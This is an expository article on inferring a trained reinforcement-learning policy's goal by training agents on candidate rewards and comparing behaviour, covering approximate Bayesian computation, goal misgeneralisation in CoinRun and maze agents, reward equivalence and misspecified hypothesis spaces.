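# Choosing candidate rewards for inferring a trained policy's goal when the true goal may not be among them

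## How training runs are used to infer a policy's goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The result is a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. Engineers write the reward function but not the policy, so they cannot determine the policy's goal just by looking at what they wrote. Several different goals may earn high reward in the training environments, and training can produce a policy with a goal that the engineers never intended. If the policy then pursues that goal competently in new situations, it has a misgeneralised goal.

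Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from summary data*, give the standard version. An agent behaves optimally in an environment whose reward function has unknown parameters, usually written θ, and the analyst must infer θ from a record of that behaviour. The record seldom identifies a single θ. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, and many less trivial rewards will fit the same record. Many researchers therefore look for a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

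One way to get such a distribution is to train new agents. The analyst proposes a candidate reward (a reward function, or a description that can be turned into one), trains an agent on it, and checks whether the new agent behaves like the policy under study. The hypothesis space is the set of all candidates that the inference can return.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The statistics behind this are easier to see in an example that doesn't involve agents. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) uses a thrown ball. The simulator takes a throwing angle, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns a distance. The problem is to infer the throwing angle from a measured distance of, say, 13 metres.

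The prior is what one believed about the angle before seeing the distance; in their example it is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. The likelihood is the probability of getting 13 metres from a given angle. The posterior is the probability of each angle once the 13 metres are known, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

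Here θ is the angle and x is the distance. The posterior has two peaks because a low throw and a high throw can both land at 13 metres, but a throw at an angle in between cannot. A single best estimate of θ would not show both ranges of angle.

For goal inference, θ is the candidate reward and x is the observed policy's behaviour. Instead of running the ball-throwing simulator, the analyst trains an agent on θ by reinforcement learning, then records what the finished agent does in episodes called rollouts. If the candidates form a finite list, "proportional to" means that the analyst multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over the list, so that the results add up to one. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) gives this formula.

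### Why the likelihood is usually out of reach

Given a full record of states and actions, the likelihood looks easy to write down. For a path ξ through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ with actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ it is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first and last factors describe the environment. The middle factor, $\pi_\theta$, is the policy of an agent with reward θ, and it is the only one that is hard to compute. It has no known formula in environments of any substantial size, so finding it requires solving the reinforcement-learning problem separately for each θ.

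Theorists sometimes avoid this problem by assuming an idealised agent. A popular choice is the maximum-entropy agent, which, in a deterministic environment, takes a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Calculating the probability itself requires dividing by the partition function, which is the sum of the same exponential over every path the agent could have taken. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) treats even this sum as too hard to estimate, and fits a network that approximates the posterior directly.

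A policy that comes out of a real training run is further still from a formula. Two runs on the same reward, differing only in their random initialisation and in the order of their experience, can end in different policies. The likelihood of a piece of behaviour x is then an average over everything that training might have produced:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \int p(x \mid \pi)\,p(\pi \mid \theta)\,d\pi$$

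The term $p(\pi \mid \theta)$ is the probability that training on θ yields the policy π. There is no way to evaluate it for a neural network. Deistler and colleagues point out that one could, with some effort, integrate out the wind in the ball example, but one could not do the same for a simulator with thousands of hidden random quantities. A training run has at least as many hidden random quantities as such a simulator.

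The analyst can draw samples from $p(x \mid \theta)$. Each training run on θ, followed by rollouts, gives one sample, just as each simulated throw at a given angle gives one distance. Simulation-based inference is the family of methods that estimate a posterior from such samples without evaluating the likelihood.

### The inference loop

Rejection approximate Bayesian computation, or rejection ABC, is the oldest and simplest of these methods. The algorithm below follows the version in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025), but replaces the generic simulator with a training run. The analyst supplies a prior over candidate rewards, a record y of the observed policy's behaviour, a tolerance ε and a number of rounds N.

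1. Draw a candidate reward θ from the prior.
2. Train a new agent on θ, starting from a fresh random initialisation.
3. Roll the agent out in the same test situations as the observed policy, and record its behaviour x.
4. Compute the summary statistics S(x), for instance how often the agent reaches each kind of object.
5. Compute the discrepancy between S(x) and S(y), a number that is zero when they agree and grows as they part.
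6. If the discrepancy is at most ε, keep θ. Otherwise discard it.
7. After N rounds, return the collection of kept candidates.

A candidate reward's share of the agents that come close enough to the observed policy approximates its posterior probability. Suppose three candidates are equally likely beforehand and 100 agents are trained on each. If 40 agents trained on the first candidate come close enough, along with 10 trained on the second and none trained on the third, the estimated posterior probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The other 60 agents trained on the first candidate may have fallen short only because training on the same reward gives different results from run to run, so they are not evidence of a mistake. The count already reflects this variation, so no one has to model it.

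Step 4 discards information, mostly on purpose. Raw trajectories almost never match exactly, so the analyst compares a few summary statistics instead. The method therefore cannot distinguish between policies that agree on those statistics, even if they differ in other ways. Adding statistics helps up to a point, but as Kelly and colleagues explain, fewer simulations then fall within a given tolerance of the data, so the analyst must either run more simulations or accept looser matches.

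Instead of accepting or rejecting each candidate in step 6, a common variant keeps them all and gives each a weight that falls as the discrepancy rises. Other variants change step 1. Plain rejection wastes most of its simulations when the prior is broad and the posterior narrow, so the Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo versions that Kelly and colleagues review draw new candidates from more promising regions. The waste matters more here than in most applications because each simulation is an entire training run.

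Neural posterior estimation also draws candidates from the prior and simulates each one, but it then uses the resulting pairs of candidate and behaviour to train a network that takes behaviour as input and outputs a distribution over candidates. Deistler and colleagues use 1,000 simulated throws in their ball example. In goal inference, this would mean training 1,000 agents, which is a lot of computation for one observed policy. It is more reasonable for examining many policies, such as snapshots saved during a long training run, because the trained network handles each new case without further simulation.

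All these versions assume that the simulator resembles the process that produced the observed policy. Someone who studies people cannot check this, because a real person's reward and learning algorithm are both unknown. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* begins with simulated demonstrators for this reason. But an analyst with the original training code can train new agents that have the same architecture, algorithm and environments as the original agent and differ only in the reward.

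### Recovering terrain preferences from path lengths

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's work is an early example of the loop with reinforcement learning inside it. They wanted to model people, and their motivating example is a commuter, Alice, who chooses her route to work by the scenery. They ask whether an observer who knows only how long each trip took can infer anything about which scenery she likes.

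The experiments use a square grid. An agent starts in a random cell on the edge and receives a large reward for reaching the centre. On the way it loses 0.05 per step, plus a penalty for each kind of difficult terrain in the cells it enters. The two or three kinds of terrain are laid out as random walls, and the unknown θ contains one weight between −1 and 0 for each kind. Moves go astray 5% of the time. The observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps the agent takes to reach the centre.

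Computing the exact likelihood requires a sum over every path that could have led from the start cell to the centre in the observed number of steps, and the number of such paths grows exponentially with their length. The ABC version avoids this sum by simulation. For each candidate θ, it trains an agent by Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state), simulates trips, and compares their lengths with the observed lengths for each start cell. The discrepancy is the logarithm of the average error.

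Each candidate takes 2,000 training episodes per unit of grid width, or 18,000 on a 9×9 grid. To limit the number of candidates, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit a Gaussian process to the discrepancies found so far. This regression method predicts the discrepancy at untried weights, with an error bar on each prediction. The algorithm picks the next weights where the prediction is low or the error bar is wide, trains agents there, adds the results and refits. At the end, they use the Gaussian process in place of the simulator and compute the approximate likelihood from it instead of from a count of accepted runs. They tried 200 candidates with two kinds of terrain and 600 with three, which on a 9×9 grid makes 3.6 million and 10.8 million training episodes. That computation is manageable for a toy grid, but one extra weight tripled it.

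To test how well ABC recovers the weights, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski measured the distance between the true weights and the mean of the inferred distribution over 30 repetitions. On small grids, they found no statistically significant difference between ABC, a second approximation and the exact method, and random guessing did worse than all three. On larger grids, where the exact method was too slow to run, the approximations still recovered the weights reliably. Their earlier workshop paper, *Modelling Human Decision-making based on Aggregate Observation Data* (2017), compared single best estimates instead of means and found that ABC did better than the exact method. They suspected that matching the overall shape of behaviour is more robust than matching individual moves. The later result neither supports nor rules out that idea.

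The shape of the inferred distribution also shows how well the data identify the reward weights. In the example shown for two kinds of terrain, the data determine the ratio of the two penalties well but leave their overall size uncertain. In other cases, the distribution was broad and the weights were poorly identified.

These results are good, but the experiment was easy in one respect, because the true goal was among the candidates. The true weights were the same in every repetition (−0.33 and −0.67 for two kinds of terrain; −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 for three), were spaced out partly to make them easier to identify, and lay inside the region that the algorithm searched. The candidate rewards covered exactly the terrain types that the agent cared about, and the observed agents came from the same simulator as the new ones. The grid world experiment therefore shows that the loop can find a goal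 in the hypothesis space from very little data. It doesn't test goals outside that space, such as one that also penalizes walking along the edge of the grid.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied the method to real people searching a computer menu, where no true parameters were available for comparison.

### One network for every candidate

The Gaussian process reduces the number of training runs, but each candidate tested still needs its own. Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, trains once for the entire hypothesis space. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues feed θ to the agent's networks as an extra input and draw a new θ at the start of every training episode. The trained weights then hold an "ensemble" of agents, with a policy for each θ in the range.

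For any θ, the networks give the probability of each action the observed agent took, so the analyst can compute a likelihood and maximize it by gradient ascent instead of sampling candidates and rejecting most of them. The method allows for an agent with noisy senses whose observations the experimenter cannot see, so the analyst must still average over possible observation histories, which Kwon and colleagues sample 50 at a time. Their θ includes the agent's assumptions about how the world changes as well as its reward, on the theory that an animal may act sensibly on a mistaken model.

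They tested it on a task in which an agent steers through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that has blinked once and vanished. The parameters inferred from 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points each closely matched the true ones. The agents were simulated from the model family under test, so the method was again recovering something that the hypothesis space contained. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, note that with real data a good fit does not imply that the agent belongs to the model class, and that the class may need expanding.

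The choice between an ensemble and separate training runs depends on the candidate rewards. An ensemble works well when the candidates form a space of numerical weights, because neighbouring values of θ produce similar policies and one network can interpolate between them. It works much less well for a list of unrelated rewards. An ensemble also gives only one policy per θ, roughly what a rational agent with that reward would do. This is a drawback for anyone studying training itself, because separate training runs show the range of policies that the reward can produce, including unusual ones.

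### Four objects

A small hypothetical example, with assumed percentages, shows how the method behaves when its assumptions fail. A policy sees two objects at a time and picks one. The four objects are a red cross, a red ring, a blue cross and a blue ring, which make six pairs. The policy picks the red cross over any other object 95% of the time. When the red cross is absent, it picks each of the two objects half the time.

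| Pair | How often the policy picks the first object |
|---|---|
| Red cross, red ring | 95% |
| Red cross, blue cross | 95% |
| Red cross, blue ring | 95% |
| Red ring, blue cross | 50% |
| Red ring, blue ring | 50% |
| Blue cross, blue ring | 50% |

The analyst sees only the agent's choices, not these percentages. Each pair comes up n times, giving 6n choices, and the six observed frequencies are the summary statistics. With n = 100, the count for a 95% pair will typically be within about two of 95, and for a 50% pair within about five of 50. A candidate reward assigns a value to each object, the simulator trains an agent on those values, and the discrepancy measures how far the new agent's six frequencies are from the observed ones. It sometimes helps to convert frequencies into values with the logistic rule, under which the log-odds of picking one object over another equal the difference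 in their values. On that scale, the red cross's value is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 higher than the values of the other three objects, which are equal.

Suppose the analyst's list has two entries, "red is good" and "crosses are good", and agents trained on either one pick the favoured kind 95% of the time and are otherwise indifferent. Each candidate gets three of the six pairs right and misses the other three by 45 percentage points. Neither is the policy's goal. A hypothesis space like this one, in which no candidate reproduces the observed behaviour when run through the simulator, is misspecified. A strict tolerance fixed in advance would reject both candidates, but analysts often set the tolerance by how close the simulations come (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski put theirs at the lowest discrepancy their model predicted), and then at least one candidate always passes. The formula for a finite list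 also cannot reject every candidate. It divides by a total taken over the list, so it will still return red, crosses or a mixture of the two, with probabilities that add up to one.

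## Deciding what a candidate reward stands for

A candidate such as "red is good" can mean either that the engineers rewarded the policy for picking red objects or that the policy now pursues red objects, whatever its training rewarded. When a goal has misgeneralised, one of these claims can be true and the other false. The analyst can use the inference loop to test either claim, and decides which, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the environments in which to train the new agents.

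### One reward, two sets of levels

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

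Suppose an analyst has the original training code and wants to know what one of these agents is pursuing. The analyst trains new agents on the coin reward, using the same architecture, algorithm and levels, and tests them with the coin in random places. The new agents also run to the end of the level. The discrepancy between their behavior and the original agent's is close to zero, so the inference returns "coin". That is the reward the original agent was trained on, but it is not what the agent pursues.

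Adding "reach the end" to the list doesn't help. If both rewards give 10 points at the spot where the coin lies in training, every training episode gets the same total under either reward, and the two runs are the same computation. The posterior therefore equals the prior. An analyst who thought "coin" nine times as likely as "end" beforehand will still think so afterwards.

Training the new agents on levels with the coin in random places distinguishes the two. The table gives the expected behaviour in test levels that also have the coin in random places, where the observed policy heads for the end of the level.

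| Candidate | New agents trained on the original levels | New agents trained with the coin in random places |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Head for the end | Head for the coin |
| Reach the end | Head for the end | Head for the end |

The row for the coin follows Langosco and colleagues' experiments, and the row for the end shows what one would expect from the reward. An analyst can learn only from the last column that the policy pursues the end of the level. The first column is useful to an outside auditor who has a policy but doesn't know its training reward. It doesn't help an engineer who wrote the reward.

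Langosco and colleagues call the two readings the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimise. They also write down a posterior over behavioural objectives and suggest likelihoods for it, including the one the inference loop samples from. But their definition doesn't specify which levels the training uses. With the original levels, "coin" would count as a behavioural objective of an agent that ignores coins.

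### How many levels must tell the goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the difference between the two kinds of level precise. Let R be the true goal, R̃ a proxy goal such as "reach the end", and $V^R(\pi;\ell)$ the expected return of policy π in level ℓ under R. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

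$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

A level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy but fall short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. The original CoinRun levels are non-distinguishing, so training on them never penalises an agent for running to the end.

A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to rule out the proxy. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the proxy can meet this standard.

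The share of distinguishing levels needed for training to produce the intended goal varies from game to game. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and that more randomisation helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world mazes and varied the share from 0.001% to 10%. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where a mouse must learn to go for cheese instead of the dish that usually comes with it, 1% was enough.

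An analyst who trains agents on candidate rewards has no reason to stay near these thresholds and can use distinguishing levels throughout. The analyst can also easily check that the runs worked by counting how often a coin-trained agent takes a coin that lies off its route. However, the definition of a distinguishing level applies in only one direction. A level that penalises end-seeking under the coin reward need not penalise coin-seeking under the end reward, so the analyst needs levels that do each. Also, touching the coin ends a CoinRun episode, so an agent trained to reach the end of randomised levels would learn to dodge the coin, which the observed policy has no reason to do. The analyst would have to stop the coin from ending the episode in those runs.

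Changing the levels also makes the simulator match the original training less closely. Agents with more varied experience may jump better or turn back more readily than the observed policy, for reasons unrelated to goals. Summary statistics of where an agent ends up will be less affected than statistics of how skilfully it gets there.

### What the agents turned out to pursue

"Reach the end of the level" can describe several goals. The agent might be trying to move right, or it might be heading for the tall wall beside the coin in training. Both goals predict the same behavior in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell them apart. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

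The same agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference between images with and without a coin. In the permeable-wall levels, its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. So the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall", though the reward was for neither. An inference from behaviour is about the actor, so an analyst who inferred the goal from the critic would get a different answer.

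Later work supports the view that the coin matters little to agents trained this way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues examined an agent's internal state and concluded that the agent probably does not represent the coin at all. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so some agents may still be slightly attracted to it.

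Agents have learned other substitute goals in other environments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

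There are sometimes more than two goals to choose between. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world with monsters. The agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. A shield earned no points but destroyed the next monster that hit the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of them. The training rewards were therefore compatible with a range of goals, from preferring shields only while there are monsters to preferring them always. In 200-step tests, where the monsters eventually disappeared, the agent collected more shields than an agent trained on long episodes but fewer than one that always preferred them. A list of candidates containing only the two extremes would miss this intermediate goal.

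The training environment helps predict the substitute, but only roughly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to go for coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that a maze agent trained on cheese within a corner region kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Whether an agent will follow colour or shape is no easier to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) trained maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. An analyst should therefore include candidates based on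 colour and candidates based on shape.

Brown and Young's results also give some reason to think that such agents have describable goals. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes absent from its training, and used the logistic rule to give each object a single score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent. Earlier training stages also still influenced the agents' preferences.

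### When two rewards count as one goal

An analyst who asks whether the true goal is on the list needs to know when two differently written rewards are the same goal. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes nothing about which policies are best:

$$R'(s,a,s') = c\,R(s,a,s'), \qquad c > 0$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. Every policy's expected return is multiplied by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

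Potential-based shaping looks like a bigger change. It adds a term built from any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

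Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so the optimal policies stay the same. If episodes end, this requires Φ to be zero at the end. For example, suppose Φ is minus the distance to the coin. With γ close to 1, shaping adds about one point for each step towards the coin and subtracts about one for each step away. The shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the plain coin reward, even though it looks like a reward for walking.

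Some pairs of rewards are equivalent only in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can replace a reward that depends on an action's outcome with its average over outcomes. For example, a reward of 1 for winning a lottery is equivalent to a reward of 0.1 for buying a ticket, as long as one ticket in ten wins. If the odds change, the two are no longer equivalent, so a claim that two rewards are the same goal should specify the environments where it holds.

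These equivalences concern optimal behaviour and may not hold in real training runs, where a shaped reward can be much easier to learn from. Scale also matters whenever choices are noisy. In the four-object example, doubling all the values under the logistic rule would raise the policy's preference for the red cross from 95% to 99.7%. The analyst can treat scale as a separate quantity that describes how reliably the agent pursues its goal. Entering rescaled copies as separate goals is a mistake, because under an even prior ten copies of "coin" would get ten times the weight of a single "end".

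A goal lies outside the hypothesis space if no candidate is equivalent to it in the environments the analyst cares about.

### Several candidates fit, or none does

Non-identifiability means more than one candidate fits the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate describe it with a function f that takes a reward and returns the behaviour it produces. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from f can separate R₁ from R₂. In goal inference, f(θ) is the range of behaviour that training on a candidate reward θ can produce, so it depends on the training levels. For "coin" and "end", f returns the same behaviour when the analyst trains on original CoinRun levels, but different behaviour when the coin's position varies.

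Langosco and colleagues use an older distinction between two sources of this ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises when the rewards differ only by something like a change of scale. More data won't help, but the analyst loses nothing by not knowing which reward is right. Experimental ambiguity arises when the rewards would lead to different behaviour in a situation missing from the record, as with rewards for moving right and for reaching the wall, before anyone made the wall permeable. The remedy is to test the policy in such a situation.

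Misspecification is the opposite trouble, since no candidate fits. More data of the same kind only makes the misfit clearer, and the analyst needs different candidates. (Skalse and Abate use the word more widely, for any wrong assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, even if some reward still fits.)

A candidate reward can match every observed choice even when the true goal is outside the candidate space. Suppose the analyst of the four-object policy tests only three pairs: red cross against blue cross, red cross against blue ring, and blue cross against blue ring. The policy chooses as "red is good" predicts on all three, although its goal is outside the space. Testing any of the other three pairs would reveal the misfit.

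### Ways to be outside the space

The simplest case is a missing feature. If an analyst of CoinRun builds candidates from the objects on the screen (coins, walls, enemies), no candidate can represent "move right", because horizontal position isn't an object. "Reach the wall" would fit the policy's behavior well in ordinary levels, but not when the wall is permeable.

The space may have all the features but not the right combination of them. The four-object policy favours an object that is both red and a cross. Separate values for red and for crosses can't express this, because the value of being a cross would have to be 2.94 to explain the choice between the two red objects and zero to explain the choice between the two blue ones.

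Some goals depend on history. For example, a policy might alternate colours. When offered a red and a blue object, it picks the colour it didn't pick last time, and when both objects are the same colour, it chooses at random. If the pairs come in random order, the choice frequencies for all six pairs settle at 50%. A candidate that gives all four objects equal value reproduces these frequencies, even though the policy is not indifferent. To infer this goal, the analyst would need both a candidate reward that refers to the previous choice and a summary statistic that records the order of choices.

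What a policy pursues may also depend on context. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a policy that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. In 5,000 mazes where the policy had to choose between them, always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A regression on features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time, so the layout partly determines which one the policy pursues. A reward for only the cheese or only the corner can't account for that. A candidate that rewards both might do better, since an agent that discounts later reward will often take whichever is nearer. Some of what looks like a change of goal could therefore be one stable goal with two parts.

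Finally, there may be no stable reward that describes the behaviour compactly. Langosco and colleagues considered a grid-world policy that had memorised one route from start to goal and moved at random anywhere else. They compared how well its trajectories were explained by an agent seeking a particular square and by a "device", meaning a policy with no assumed goal. The memorising policy had a 0.0674 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location. A search through goal squares will still return a best match for the memorising policy, but that square will describe its behaviour poorly and won't represent a goal.

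### Why the space needs limits

It might seem that an analyst could avoid all of this by allowing every possible reward. The trouble is that some reward then fits any policy whatsoever. For a policy that takes the action π(s) in each state s, define

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy receives the maximum reward at every step, and any deviation lowers the total reward, so it is the only optimal policy. If its actions depend on the past, the state s can include the past. If it acts at random, it is still optimal under the zero reward.

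McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove more generally that when an observer can attribute both a goal and beliefs about the environment to an agent, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some such attribution. In their proof, the agent is assumed to believe that it can succeed only by acting exactly as it does. They doubt that this would often usefully explain a real agent, and they acknowledge that their framework offers no way to tell which attributions are better.

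The reward $R_\pi$ is useless for the analyst's purpose because it restates the policy. The analyst must already know what the policy does in every state to write it down, so it cannot predict behaviour that is still unknown. "Move right" is a far shorter description, and it predicted what the CoinRun agent would do at a wall it could pass through.

Whether a goal lies outside the space thus depends on which candidates the analyst includes. In their grid world, Langosco and colleagues allow one candidate for each accessible square, and each gives a reward of 1 on its square and 0 elsewhere. A policy that visits two squares in turn is outside that space. Adding ordered pairs of squares brings it inside, but a policy that visits three is still outside. An analyst who keeps extending the list will eventually have a candidate for every route, including the one that the memorising policy repeats.

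## Building candidates from weighted features

An analyst can get a large space of candidates by describing each situation with a few numbers, called features, and letting the reward be a weighted sum of them. A feature might be 1 when the agent touches a red object and 0 otherwise, or it might be the agent's distance from a wall. With d features φ₁ to φ_d, the reward in state s is

$$R_w(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

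A candidate reward is then a list of d weights, and the hypothesis space is every list the prior allows. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used this form in their terrain experiments, with one weight for each kind of terrain.

The weights are easy to read. If the features are on the same scale, a weight of 2 on "red" and 0 on "cross" describes a policy that responds to colour but not to shape. The method also needs few weights. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, but ten weights give a value to every one, including objects the analyst never tested.

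The linear form also makes some of the search almost free. A policy's expected return is the weight vector times the policy's expected feature totals:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_w(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The analyst estimates μ once for each policy from its rollouts, and can then score that policy under any weights w with a single multiplication. If an agent trained earlier in the search has a much higher return under w than the observed policy does, w explains the observed policy poorly, and the analyst may be able to skip training on w. Candidates that this check doesn't rule out still need training runs.

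### Why each feature costs more training runs

Suppose each weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and a new agent matches the observed policy only if every weight is within 0.1 of the right value. A random draw gets one weight right about one time in ten, so it gets d weights right about one time in $10^d$. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), one training run in a simplified maze game took about 40 GPU minutes. At that rate, each accepted candidate takes about 67 GPU hours with two features, 278 GPU days with four, and 76 GPU years with six. A run in the original version of the game took 60 times as long.

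*Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (Lawless, Robert and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for rejection ABC. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the acceptance rate falls in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$, where d is the number of weights, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every noisy summary statistic. The results require at least d precise statistics, because fewer could not determine all the weights. Precise statistics beyond the first d don't lower the acceptance rate.

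An analyst can measure an agent's choices as precisely as they like by running more rollouts, but this won't remove the differences between two agents trained on the same reward. Every statistic therefore remains noisy evidence about the reward.

Barber, Voss and Webster (2013), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, work out how the number of noisy statistics, q, affects the computation needed to reduce error. The error falls as the computation raised to the power −2/(q + 4), so halving it takes 8 times the computation with two statistics and 32 times with six, compared with 4 times for ordinary random sampling. They warn against using the formula to compare problems with different q, because it leaves out a constant that depends on the problem.

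A better search reduces these numbers, but they still grow as weights are added. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tripled their budget when they added a third terrain weight. For larger problems, they suggest searching only the few directions in weight space that change behaviour most, and starting each training run from a policy already trained on nearby weights. Starting from a trained policy saves time, but the earlier reward can still influence the new agent's behaviour, which would then not fairly represent what its own reward produces.

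### A goal that two weights cannot express

The four-object policy picks the red cross 95% of the time and is otherwise indifferent. Give the analyst two features, "red" and "cross", each equal to 1 or 0, so that an object's value is

$$V = w_r\,\text{red} + w_c\,\text{cross}$$

The logistic rule gives a probability of $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for picking an object whose value is z higher than the other's. The red cross and the blue cross differ only in colour, and so do the red ring and the blue ring. In both pairs the difference in value is $w_r$. To match the policy, the weight must satisfy

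$$\sigma(w_r) = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; w_r = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

$$\sigma(w_r) = 0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; w_r = 0$$

No value of $w_r$ satisfies both equations. Changing $w_c$ doesn't help, because it cancels in each pair. Adding weights for "blue" and "ring" doesn't help either, because $w_r$ would then be replaced by the red weight minus the blue weight in both equations. The result doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Any linear reward gives red the same advantage over blue among crosses as among rings, so if choices depend only on the difference in value, it predicts the same choice rates for both shapes.

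The repair is a third feature, the product of the other two, which equals 1 only for the red cross.

| Object | Red | Cross | Red × cross | Value with weights 0, 0 and 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.94 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only these weights reproduce all six choice frequencies. The red weight must be 0 because the policy is indifferent between the two rings, and the cross weight must be 0 because it is indifferent between the two blue objects. The product term must therefore account for all of the 2.94.

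The repaired space can represent any assignment of values to the four objects, so it is no longer simpler than a list of those values. The number of pairwise products grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45, and each product the analyst includes adds a weight to search over.

### The preferences of 298 maze agents

The four-object policy is hypothetical, so we can't use it to estimate how often trained agents have preferences that a weighted sum can't express. Brown and Young collected relevant data by training agents in random 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The training goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Some agents trained on a single goal,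 while others trained for 3 million steps on one goal and then 3 million on another.

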